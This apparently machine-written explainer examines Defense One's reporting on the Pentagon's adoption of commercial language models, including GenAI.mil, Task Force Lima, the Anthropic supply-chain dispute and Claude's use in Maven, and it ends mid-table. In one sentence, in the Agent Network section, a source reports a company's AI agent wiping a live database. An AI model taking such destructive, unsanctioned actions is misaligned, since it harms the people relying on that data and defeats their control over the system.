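# Defense One's coverage of generative AI and AI companies in the Pentagon

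## Defense One and the Pentagon's turn to commercial AI

Defense One is an American online trade publication about defense policy and military technology. Since 2023 it has reported on how the US Defense Department (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) buys and uses large language models, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, which all make such models, appear repeatedly in the coverage. Its reporting draws on official announcements, anonymous sources, contracts, company policies and court rulings, which vary widely in reliability.

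### The publication and its owner

Defense One began in July 2013 as a joint project of the publisher Atlantic Media and its subsidiary Government Executive Media Group, whose titles served federal managers. Government Executive (2013) announced the launch and named Kevin Baron as executive editor, with Stephanie Gaskell and Kedar Pavgi also on staff. An early profile, Digiday's *Atlantic Media takes a page from Quartz with Defense One*, counted eight full-time editorial staff, who published three or four original pieces a day. The newsroom has stayed about that size, and Defense One now lists seven journalists, including the executive editor, Bradley Peniston.

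In March 2020 the private-equity firm Growth Catalyst Partners bought a controlling stake in Defense One's parent company from Atlantic Media, according to GovExec's *Growth Catalyst Partners Acquires Significant Stake in Government Executive Media Group* (2020). The parent company, now called GovExec, bought a group of rival titles a year later, including the federal technology magazine FCW, according to GovConWire's *GovExec Buys Public Sector 360 From 1105 Media* (2021). GovExec later merged FCW with its own technology site, Nextgov, to form Nextgov/FCW.

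Defense One is written for people in the military, in government and in the firms that sell to them, as well as interested citizens. The size of its readership is harder to establish because the figures come from the company itself. GovExec's *Ten Years of Defense One* (2023) claimed well over a million page views a month, most of them from senior people in defense. At the time of the Digiday profile, the measurement firm comScore found the traffic too low to count, while the site reported more than 600,000 visitors a month. The publisher, Daniela Fayer, told Digiday that the quality of the audience mattered more than its size. That is reasonable for a trade title, because a contractor will pay to reach a few thousand people who write requirements and sign contracts.

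### Who writes the AI coverage

Most of the relevant articles are by Patrick Tucker, the science and technology editor, who was already on the staff in the site's first decade. Alexandra Kelley and Frank Konkel, the editor-in-chief of all of GovExec, write mainly for Nextgov/FCW. Kelley reported the growth of the Pentagon's AI portal in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). She and Konkel wrote *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) in June 2026. John Croxton covered the September 2026 appeals ruling against Anthropic.

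The sister sites share copy. Both of the Kelley pieces ran on Defense One, but the metadata on both pages lists the Nextgov version as the original. Copy also goes from Defense One to Nextgov, which carries many of Tucker's articles. A story that appears on both sites is therefore a single source.

Defense One publishes opinion in a separate section, "Ideas", which takes commentary from outside writers, including serving and retired officials. Baron's favorite example was an op-ed by John Allen, the former commander in Afghanistan, who told him that he had handed President Obama a printed copy when Obama asked what to do about the Islamic State. "Ideas" pieces present their writers' arguments and are not Defense One's reporting. The news coverage also includes judgment. Tucker's article on the Pentagon's AI strategy ran under the headline *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration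 strategy*. Grok is xAI's model, and "ethics are out" is an interpretation of the strategy.

### Advertising and sponsors

Digiday described three sources of income: display advertising, sponsored content (articles that a company pays for) and events. Early advertisers included AT&T, PricewaterhouseCoopers and the weapons maker Northrop Grumman. Events matter most for the AI coverage, because GovExec earns money from the annual Defense One Tech Summit and its reporters get news there.

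GovExec's sponsor prospectus, *Defense One Tech Summit*, offers an "Elite Underwriter" 15 minutes on stage with its own experts and content, its branding on the event materials, and the full list of registrants afterwards.

Google has paid for speaking slots at Defense One's events. Defense One's *Agenda* for June 2025 lists an "Elite Underwriter Session sponsored by Google", in which an employee of Google Public Sector, the company's government sales arm, spoke about adopting AI. Google Public Sector was an underwriter again at the June 2026 summit, with a talk on using its Gemini model on GenAI.mil, a portal that Defense One's reporters cover. Defense One also lists Microsoft as an underwriter of the 2026 summit. OpenAI employees sat on panels in both years, but neither panel was labeled as sponsored. The agendas don't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI has ever paid Defense One, since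 they would not record other purchases, such as banner advertisements.

GovExec labels sponsored articles on the site "sponsor content" and puts them under a separate web address. GovExec's president hosted Google's paid sessions at the 2025 summit, and the head of its research business hosted them in 2026, while Defense One's editors ran the unsponsored panels. Baron said in the 2023 anniversary piece that the events "serve one purpose: journalism", but the same page ends by offering companies "brand elevation" and "powerful topical alignment", so the events also have a commercial purpose. The money alone does not show that a sponsor ever changed a story. Showing that would require an altered article or a measured difference between the treatment of sponsors and of everyone else.

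The summit has a more visible effect on where the news comes from, because officials and vendors who agree to speak have something they want to announce. At the summit in June 2023, Pentagon officials explained their view of ChatGPT, and Defense One reported it. On June 16, 2026, the day an OpenAI employee joined a panel that Konkel moderated, Konkel and Kelley published OpenAI's forecast for ChatGPT's arrival at the Pentagon.

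### What the models do, and where they may run

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text. Training adjusts the network's numbers until it predicts well which word, or part of a word, comes next. The model writes by repeating that prediction, and further training makes its answers more useful. A "frontier model" is one of the most capable models available at a given time.

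Predicting the next word rewards what is likely, and likely is not the same as true. A model can therefore produce a reference, a unit name or a quantity of fuel that has exactly the right form and corresponds to nothing. The usual term is hallucination. In June 2023, Defense One's *The Pentagon’s Ambitious AI Plans Look Less and Less Like ChatGPT* gave two reasons for it. Text scraped from millions of websites contains a lot that is false, and a model may still invent things when its makers have chosen the text with care. (The article also put it that such models "frequently lie", which is loose: a lie needs an intention to deceive, and a wrong prediction does not.)

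An invented sentence reads as smoothly as a correct one, which is a problem for military users. A staff officer who asks for a summary of 300 pages of reports wants to avoid reading them, and the officer's commander may move people based on that summary. Maynard Holliday, then a deputy chief technology officer at the Pentagon, told the 2023 summit that senior commanders had said in 2015 that they would not use autonomous systems they could not trust. He thought they would want to know how a tool was trained and on what data. Andrew Moore, an adviser to US Central Command who had come from Google, expected the breakthrough there to be a "knowledge graph" instead, which stores objects and the relationships between them (for example, linking a ship to its owner and to payments) and lets software draw inferences from the links.

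Models have improved enormously since then, and the Pentagon now offers chatbots to its whole workforce, but the warning remains. Joint Base San Antonio, a military installation in Texas, told its personnel that GenAI.mil comes with a reminder to double-check everything it provides. Double-checking works for a memo on a subject the writer knows, but much less well for the 300 pages.

Where a model may run depends on the information it will handle. Much military work is unclassified, and some of it can be published. But a large part is controlled unclassified information (CUI), such as personnel records or a contractor's technical data, which law or policy requires people to protect even though it is not secret. Classified information, secret and above, is kept on separate government networks, where installing software requires special approval.

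The Pentagon assigns cloud services an "Impact Level" based on the sensitivity of the information they can handle. Level 5 covers the more sensitive kinds of controlled unclassified information, and Level 6 covers information classified up to secret. GenAI.mil launched with a version of Gemini that the department had cleared for Level 5, according to Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The clearance applies only to a particular installation of a model, not to the public website of the same name. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* describes a custom version of ChatGPT that runs in authorized government cloud infrastructure.

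Tucker explained what the preparation involves in an August 2026 article that also ran in Nextgov as *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. A defense official told him that controlled unclassified information (CUI) "is stuff that cannot be on a commercial model". Engineers have to find computing capacity, track users and what each may see, and assemble the data the model will draw on. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, and the National Security Agency then looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

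"The Pentagon uses ChatGPT" and "the Pentagon uses Claude" can refer to use on different networks, and a story about one network is not evidence about the other. ChatGPT on GenAI.mil is for unclassified work. Claude, Anthropic's model, reached military planners through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and planning operations.

### Chronology

- August 2023: The Pentagon sets up Task Force Lima, under its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), to study generative AI.
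- July 2025: Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI win Pentagon awards, as reported by Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*.
- December 9, 2025: The War Department (2025) announces GenAI.mil, with Google's Gemini as its first model.
- February 27, 2026: President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*.
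- March 4, 2026: Defense officials notify Anthropic that it is a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that restricts its use in defense contracts. The date comes from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026).
- August 27, 2026: Judge Rita Lin strikes down a designation as unconstitutional, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).
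- August 31, 2026: ChatGPT joins GenAI.mil.
- September 11, 2026: The Pentagon expects to have all classified AI work off Anthropic by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.
- September 25, 2026: A federal appeals court upholds a parallel designation, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).
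- October 13, 2026: Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*.

The two rulings do not strictly contradict each other, because the Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different statutes and each court ruled on one of them.

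### Three kinds of evidence

An official statement shows what the department or a company wants people to know, and when. It also creates a record that can be checked against later events. In June 2026, OpenAI said it expected ChatGPT to be on the portal in early July, but the launch came on August 31. A statement cannot show whether a tool works. The figure of almost 1.7 million users in Kelley's July headline doesn't measure how often people came back or whether the results they got were any good.

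An unnamed source may know things that no official would announce. The reporter knows who the source is and can weigh position and motive, but the reader has only the article's description. Tucker's ChatGPT story quotes a defense official and an OpenAI official who asked for anonymity only because the announcement was not yet out, so they were giving the official line a few hours early. The same article quotes a former defense official who had been involved in testing models for the portal and called the process "arduous". This source is more informative, with direct experience and perhaps less reason to promote the product. Unnamed sources are easiest to check when they make claims that later events can prove wrong, such as the forecast in Tucker's February 2026 article *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools: sources*.

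A contract, a company's usage policy (its published rules on what customers may do with its AI) or a judge's opinion has fixed wording, so a reader can check a reporter's summary against it. But the terms of a contract or policy don't show whether anyone has used the AI in the ways they forbid or permit. A court answers only the legal question before it, based on the record that the parties filed.

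It also matters whether a reader has the document itself or only an account of it. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* reported that when the Pentagon announced agreements in 2026 with other AI companies for classified settings, it said they had accepted "lawful operational use" of their technology. The contracts may contain conditions that this official statement leaves out. Headlines also leave out context. The headline of Croxton (2026), *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, was right about that day's ruling but didn't mention that Anthropic had won the parallel case a month earlier.

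## What officials announced: Task Force Lima, the contracts and GenAI.mil

At Defense One's Tech Summit in June 2023, Maynard Holliday ruled out giving Pentagon staff ChatGPT "in its present instantiation," the publication reported. He wanted the department to train large language models on its own data and run them on its own computing, in the cloud or on its premises. It could then encrypt the exchanges and analyze the models' output.

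Andrew Moore, the Central Command adviser, argued for knowledge graphs over text generators. Many of the command's analysts had spent hours studying drone footage to work out how people were behaving and who might be a threat. AI could already identify objects in the footage. Moore wanted software to work out how "all these dots on maps" were connected, even when an adversary was trying to hide the connections. Each link in a graph can point to the record behind it, so an analyst can check it, whereas a chatbot's sentence doesn't point to its source unless someone builds that in. But a graph made from poor records will also be wrong. Mike Horowitz, who led the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, said that cleaning and labeling the department's data was slow, partly because the department had designed its data systems to be independent of each other.

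Holliday proposed testing to address the commanders' worries about trust. He said trust would start with good design and early trials by soldiers, then rise or fall with the evidence of how well a tool worked. He conceded that measuring it needed more research. Central Command was already holding short, repeated exercises in which troops looked for faults in new software and developers changed it in response.

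### Task Force Lima

Two months after the summit, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks set up Task Force Lima to study generative AI for the whole department. Information about its work comes mainly from Pentagon documents and the trade sites Nextgov and DefenseScoop, not from Defense One. Hicks told the task force to "develop, evaluate, recommend, and monitor" the technology's use in its founding memo, *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Department of Defense, 2023). It was to speed up promising projects, connect scattered ones, assess what training and policy they would need, teach responsible use, and coordinate with other agencies, companies and universities.

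Navy Captain Xavier Lugo ran Task Force Lima with a core team of about 15. His first job was to find out what people wanted, so he sent an inquiry around the department, and the CDAO (2023) invited staff to submit ideas through a web portal. By late 2023 he had about 180 "use cases", he said in DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima’s exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases*. By spring 2024 he had nearly 230, according to DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima preps new space for generative AI experimentation*.

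Those numbers measure demand. Lugo's list included projects already under way, projects the task force thought should go ahead, and projects it only wanted to learn more about. Hicks described the same list to reporters as more than 180 instances where the tools "could add value" with oversight, which makes it sound more like a finding than an inventory. But she also said that most commercial systems were not yet mature enough to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

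In Nextgov's *DOD’s generative AI task force looks for ‘blind spots’* (2024), Lugo said that in roughly 60 percent of the cases people were asking only for a chatbot. He illustrated the risk with a tool that summarizes a day's email, which is useful unless it leaves out a message ordering the user to a meeting with their boss.

The task force could recommend rules but not issue them. It drafted interim guidance on language models, but few people saw the guidance because it was classified. Each service could set stricter rules than the department's, and the Space Force temporarily stopped its members from using web-based chatbots for work.

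In December 2024 the task force reported its results, which the Pentagon published as the CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*. Hallucination, security weaknesses and poor testing methods still limited where the department could safely use the models. Trials were running short of computing power, and purchasing rules written for hardware did not work well for software. The main recommendation was to use commercial products wherever possible and save the department's research money for military tasks those products could not handle. The CDAO also wanted licenses for frontier models, more trials, and plain-language guidance for users.

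The CDAO recommended closing the task force in the same document, and the Pentagon did so that month, a little ahead of its 18-month limit. Radha Plumb, then head of the CDAO, said it had made so much progress that the department could move on to "actual execution", according to Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell*. Plumb had good reason to call the project a success, since her own office was closing it early. The summary partly supports her, since it makes concrete recommendations and assigns each remaining task to an office, but it also shows that the hard problems were still unsolved when the task force handed them over.

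The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell took over the practical work. The CDAO ran it with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying from technology companies. The cell was to run trials in 15 areas that the task force had identified. The CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* lists eight kinds of warfighting task, such as operational planning, and seven kinds of administration, such as procurement. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell* reports that Plumb announced $100 million for the first efforts: $35 million for four trials of frontier AI, $40 million for small businesses, $20 million for computing and test environments, and $5 million for experiments with users. She would not say when any of the technology would reach the troops, because that depended on the tests.

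### Partnerships and contracts

Meanwhile, AI companies were reaching the military through firms that already sold to it. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that US intelligence and defense agencies could use Claude through Palantir's software on Amazon's cloud. Palantir already had a system cleared to handle information classified up to secret, so Anthropic did not have to build one. A month later, OpenAI and Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons, said they would work together on defenses against drones. Both announcements came from the companies, and neither shows that an agency had bought anything.

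The Pentagon awarded contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in mid-2025. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described the OpenAI and xAI contracts as worth "up to $200 million each", and the Anthropic and Google contracts had the same limit.

"Up to" signals a ceiling, the most the Pentagon may pay under an agreement. The department commits money in stages, as it orders work, and can stop far short of the limit. Its contract notice for OpenAI, published a month before the other three awards, put the value at $200 million, without "up to," and showed about $2 million, or 1 percent, committed at the outset. A reporter who wrote of "a $200 million contract" would have been following the official wording, but readers could still have thought that OpenAI had received $200 million. Adding the four ceilings to get an $800 million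 program also treats the maximum as money already committed.

### From NIPRGPT to GenAI.mil

Staff had a chatbot before those contracts. In June 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, named after NIPRNet, the military's unclassified network. It had 80,000 users within three months and 700,000 by the time the Pentagon closed it in December 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. The Army, which had its own tool, CamoGPT, blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025 over cybersecurity and data concerns.

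Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon domesticated the chatbot* (2024) described the safeguards on these early tools. NIPRGPT ran on a closed military network, which made it harder for users' questions to leak. Some systems had several models check each other's answers, on the theory that two different models are unlikely to make the same mistake. But models trained on much of the same web text can share its errors, which makes this check less reliable. Others used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a chosen set of documents and the model then writes its answer from them. The user can look up the passages, though the model may still misread them.

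The task force had recommended expanding NIPRGPT and CamoGPT to keep employees from typing sensitive material into public chatbots. A year later the Pentagon replaced NIPRGPT with a commercial product. GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini, and became the only approved platform. Some employees thought the pop-up inviting them to use it was a cybersecurity test, according to the official news story *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then emailed everyone that he expected "every member of the department to log in, learn it". Lopez pointed readers to online training, but a week after the launch DefenseScoop reported that, according to its sources, the Pentagon had not yet issued comprehensive guides or formal training.

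Some accounts confused what officials had announced with what staff could use. In February 2026, Air & Space Forces Magazine described ChatGPT as a recent addition to GenAI.mil and xAI's Grok as already there. Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) that both arrived on August 31, ChatGPT after months of security testing. OpenAI's February announcement was also imprecise about the number of users, calling GenAI.mil a platform "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel", which is roughly the whole workforce. The War Department's own release about the partnership, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, gave a little over one million users.

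### How many people use it

A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop in early February 2026 that GenAI.mil had 1.1 million unique users, and Kelley reported almost 1.7 million for Defense One at the start of July. As a share of a workforce of about 3 million, that is a rise from 37 percent to 57 percent in five months. The true shares may be lower, because contractors can also use GenAI.mil and the 3 million covers only military members and civilian employees.

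Edwards (2026) writes in *Cameron Stanley* that Kelley's story drew on remarks Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, made at an Amazon Web Services conference. So the number came from the official responsible for the portal, speaking at a vendor's event. It is probably a fair count of accounts, since computers record them automatically.

But the count includes anyone who logged in once in December because the defense secretary had told everyone to. The number of prompts, the questions and instructions people type, is a better guide to how often people use GenAI.mil. In May 2026 the Pentagon's research office reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 44 prompts per user in five and a half months, or about two a week. Many of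 those users had joined late, and the average doesn't distinguish people who tried it once from people who depend on it.

James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, estimated in September that about half a million people used generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). That would be about 17 percent of the workforce. It was a spoken estimate, but half a million daily users is substantial adoption, and a more informative figure than the 1.7 million.

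Mazol also said that only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. GenAI.mil had about two and a half times as many users as NIPRGPT, which had reached 700,000 before the new portal replaced it. That comparison is a better measure of what GenAI.mil added than the twentyfold increase from 80,000 to 1.7 million.

In the same week that Mazol gave the total as 1.7 million users, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure for a single week in Defense One's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. If both figures count the same thing, they can't both be right, because a week's users can't outnumber everyone who has ever used the portal. Mazol's figure may have been out of date, as officials had been giving it since the start of July, before ChatGPT and Grok arrived. The weekly figure could also count some people twice,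 for instance once for each model they tried.

Officials have offered anecdotes as evidence that the tools help. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said that AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026). Jacob Glassman, another official, said that a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil to write its best report in five years. He did not say which report, and the team itself had judged the quality. The time savings may well be real, because language models are good at drafting routine documents. But comparing the five hours with 200 hours of staff work is fair only if the five hours include checking the draft. A proper test would have some teams write similar reports with the tool and others without it, then compare their hours and errors.

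### The 2023 plan and the tools the Pentagon bought

Holliday planned to have models trained on Pentagon data and run on Pentagon computers. The Pentagon instead offered its staff government versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. By 2026 Mazol was calling the department's earlier in-house models "homebrew", and Stanley described its purchasing as "commercial-first", an approach close to what the task force had recommended in 2024.

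The department kept the security part of the plan. The models run in approved environments, and OpenAI does not train on what military users type. GenAI.mil also uses the department's data, through retrieval-augmented generation on documents that users supply. The model receives the data when someone asks a question, instead of being trained on it as Holliday described. This costs less than training, and the department can switch to a newer model without retraining it.

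Holliday had ruled out ChatGPT only in its 2023 form, so the custom version that arrived three years later does not contradict him. Defense One's 2023 headline, which described the Pentagon's plans as looking "less and less like ChatGPT", was a fair summary of what officials said at the summit but a poor guide to what they would buy. Moore's prediction about knowledge graphs is harder to judge because he was talking about Central Command's intelligence work, not a chatbot for the whole workforce.

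Computing power is still a problem. The task force warned of a shortage in 2024, and in September 2026 Stanley said the spread of AI into every product scared him, "mainly because of capacity". He wanted the department to stop using larger models than a job required.

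## What unnamed sources said about military use and replacing Claude

Officials published launch dates and user counts for GenAI.mil, which handles only unclassified work. They said much less about the classified networks where the military used Claude, so most public information about that use comes from unnamed sources.

Defense One's most detailed article of this kind, *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*, came out on February 26, 2026, a day before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic to give up two limits on military use of Claude. In it, people "familiar with the fight" between the department and the company described what losing the model would involve. These people could have worked at the Pentagon, at Anthropic or at a contractor such as Palantir, and each organization had a different stake in the answer.

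### Why Claude was the only frontier model on classified networks

Defense One reported that the military had two large generative models on its classified networks, of which only Claude was a frontier model. In September, Emil Michael, the research undersecretary, acknowledged to reporters on the record that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and that this was a mistake, according to Vincent.

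Scientific American says Anthropic was cleared in late 2024, while GZERO Media (2026) says classified use began in July 2025. They may be describing different events, since Anthropic's partnership with Palantir and Amazon began in November 2024 and its own Pentagon contract followed in July 2025.

A defense official told Defense One that Claude came first partly because it was the easiest model to deploy on Amazon Web Services. Amazon supplies the largest share of the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the Pentagon's main arrangement for buying cloud computing. A model is easier to install inside a classified network if it already runs on the same kind of cloud.

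Defense One then listed each company's partners. Anthropic trains its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google uses its own chips and cloud, xAI works with Oracle, and OpenAI's main partner was Microsoft, though it had recently made a deal with Amazon too. The list makes the official's explanation plausible, but it mixes the chips that train a model with the cloud that runs the finished product. The chips matter less here, and engineers can adapt a model to new hardware. Anthropic, for example, had started on Nvidia chips.

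A named source supports the Amazon connection. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, discussed Claude's place in the Maven Smart System with The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which described Claude as deeply integrated into Maven and Maven as running on Amazon's cloud. Anthropic's rivals also faced an obstacle besides the cloud. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that in mid-February the Pentagon was still negotiating with OpenAI, Google and xAI over terms for classified work.

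### What a switch would take

Defense One's sources said operators would have to do three things to replace Claude. They would have to reconfigure the data they fed into the model, because instructions and document formats that work well with Claude may work badly with another model. They would have to re-examine how they shared data in real time with the intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely. And they would have to validate the replacement by testing whether it behaves as the military expects, because Claude's good results on a task are not evidence that Grok can do it.

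A Reuters report that ran in Air Force Times after the designation gave an example of the first job. Two people familiar with the matter said Maven used prompts and workflows (chains of automated tasks) built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said Palantir would have to install another model and rebuild parts of its software.

Defense One's sources estimated that it could take the military three months or longer to get a tool as powerful as Claude back on its classified networks, and twelve months or longer to replace the capability. Both estimates could be right, since engineers can install a new model long before anyone has rebuilt everything that depended on the old one. But the article doesn't explain the difference or make clear whether the same people gave both numbers. There was also no good baseline, because the Pentagon was reportedly still asking its commands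 how much they used Anthropic's products.

A defense official was more optimistic, telling Defense One that more frontier models would be widely available on GenAI.mil "before summer". But this did not address what the other sources said, because a new chatbot on an unclassified portal would not have replaced Claude on a secret network.

The longest estimate came from a named source, Joe Saunders, the chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security. He told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when one system replaces another. His estimate is sometimes misattributed to Reuters itself. An unnamed contractor in the same report said only "months".

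Reuters also quoted a Pentagon technologist who said that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, expecting a settlement before the six-month phase-out ended. Another official said that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", and that some had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven* reported that Colonel Arlon Smith, citing the department's guidance, said on March 20 that the Marine Corps would not use Claude in Maven.

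### Claude in the Iran war

Several newsrooms reported that the military used Claude in its 2026 campaign against Iran, after President Trump had ordered agencies to phase it out. Capital Brief relayed the Washington Post's sources, who said that Claude was embedded in Maven, which was providing real-time targeting and ranking targets. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) relayed CBS News's sources. Reuters's own sources said that the military was still using Claude despite the blacklisting. The Post, CBS News and Reuters each did their own reporting, but the same few people may have talked to more than one of them.

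The use did not by itself breach the president's order, which gave the military six months to stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came close to confirming the use on the record. He said it was a priority that troops not be "deprived of important tools in the middle of major combat operations", according to Fortune (2026). The remark strongly implies that Claude was one of those tools, but it does not show what Claude did.

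Kane and Chaudhry (2026) wrote in a commentary, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. They cited the Washington Post but stated the claim as fact. Capital Brief kept the word "sources" when it relayed the Post's reporting on Claude's role in the campaign. A claim from unnamed people can lose that label after one or two retellings, and readers of the commentary would have to follow the link to find out what the claim is based on.

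The 1,000 targets also describe Maven as a whole, which includes much more than Claude. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Computer-vision models, which recognize objects in images, find possible targets in satellite or drone video and mark them with a yellow box. A user can then select a target, see which aircraft or other weapons are nearby, and compare them by measures such as time to strike. A language model could help sort reports or rank a list, but the 1,000 targets don't show how much of the work it did. GZERO Media's figure, that the military could process five times as many targets a day with language models on board, is also a limited measure of Claude, because it counts how many targets the military could process, not how many it would identify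 correctly.

Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American on the record that Claude worked more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. She said it sat on top of existing software and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. Her description is compatible with the Post's account, because a model can help draw up a target list without being able to act on it. None of these accounts establishes how carefully people checked the list before they acted.

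Shanahan said that in an earlier case, after US forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, an image circulated that showed Claude operating alongside Maven during the operation. He did not claim firsthand knowledge of Claude's use.

### Maven's growing role and the Agent Network

Maven became more important while the Pentagon was removing Claude from it. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg decided to make it a "program of record", which gives it stable funding, according to a memo described in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). All the combatant commands, the regional and functional headquarters that run operations, were already using Maven.

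Palantir is also a main contractor on a newer project, the Agent Network, which Defense One covered in *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as running a scheduled search. The network's agents will continuously scan intelligence feeds and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders. The Pentagon promised in its press release that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

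A commander who picks one of three options has made the decision, consistent with that assurance, but the software has determined which three the commander sees. If the options arrive within seconds and the commander is expected to answer about as quickly, there is little time to look for a fourth.

Defense One contrasted the announcement with two outside views. Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the technology company Infosys, had argued that language models must fail on some hard tasks. (Defense One called him a former chief executive of SAP, but he had been its chief technology officer.) A model does a limited amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word), so it cannot complete a task that needs more computation than its tokens allow. This limit applies to a model working alone, but an agent can use more tokens or hand a calculation to ordinary software. Illia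 Pashkov, who runs SINT Labs and edits a publication about agents, said he had watched agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He also described a company whose agent had wiped a live database.

The unnamed source in that article is a Pentagon intelligence security official with no direct role in the Agent Network. The official was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents but said that keeping track of them all was a major challenge. Defense One reported that governing every one would be nearly impossible. The official's comments are useful testimony about the department in general, but not evidence about whether the Agent Network works.

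### ChatGPT Mil and Grok

Tucker's August 31 article, which Nextgov also carried, described how ChatGPT Mil, the version of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, was built. Work had begun in February. The defense official who briefed Tucker said that engineers built the product in an environment separate from the commercial model because controlled unclassified information can't go into the public one. They also had to find computing power, work out what each user may see, and anticipate what users would ask. The Defense Information Systems Agency built the environment, and the National Security Agency looked for ways that an attacker could break in and ways that the model could get out.

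Most of the proposed uses were paperwork. An OpenAI official suggested that Northern Command, which is responsible for defending North America, could use the new system to plan disaster response with the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and that logistics staff could use it to reconcile supply and maintenance updates or draft transport requirements. The OpenAI official made these suggestions on launch day, before anyone had tried them on the system. The defense official preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text.

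Officials from both organizations told Tucker that they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. That assurance did not cover OpenAI's models on other networks. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT was a poor fit for combat because it needs a network connection and a lot of computing power. But ten days later, Michael said that troops using Maven had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and "liked it a lot better than Anthropic", as Vincent reported.

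Tucker also wrote that the Pentagon had agreed to bring xAI's model, Grok, to the portal but had not announced a deployment. His article went up at 9 a.m. in Washington, and at 5 p.m. that day Vincent reported that both ChatGPT and Grok were available. Tucker's statement appears to have been accurate when he published it. His sources were briefing him on a ChatGPT announcement and either did not know about Grok or did not mention it.

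Claude had been due on GenAI.mil as well. In December 2025 officials said that it would soon follow Gemini along with ChatGPT and Grok, and the dispute ended that plan. One official who spoke to Vincent anonymously in September was paying for Claude at home, and claimed to get as much done there in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as access to the email inbox and the ability to build agents, so the gap says little about Claude against Gemini or ChatGPT. (Pentagon staff had been teaching sailors to build AI agents in July, so access may have varied from one office to another.)

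### Forecasts and outcomes

Michael said on September 10 that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved off Anthropic, that the Maven work had moved "months ago", and that the rest would move by the end of the month. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) gave the same figure, citing Bloomberg. The figure in both reports comes from Michael, so the second report does not confirm it.

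| Forecast or report | Who gave it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
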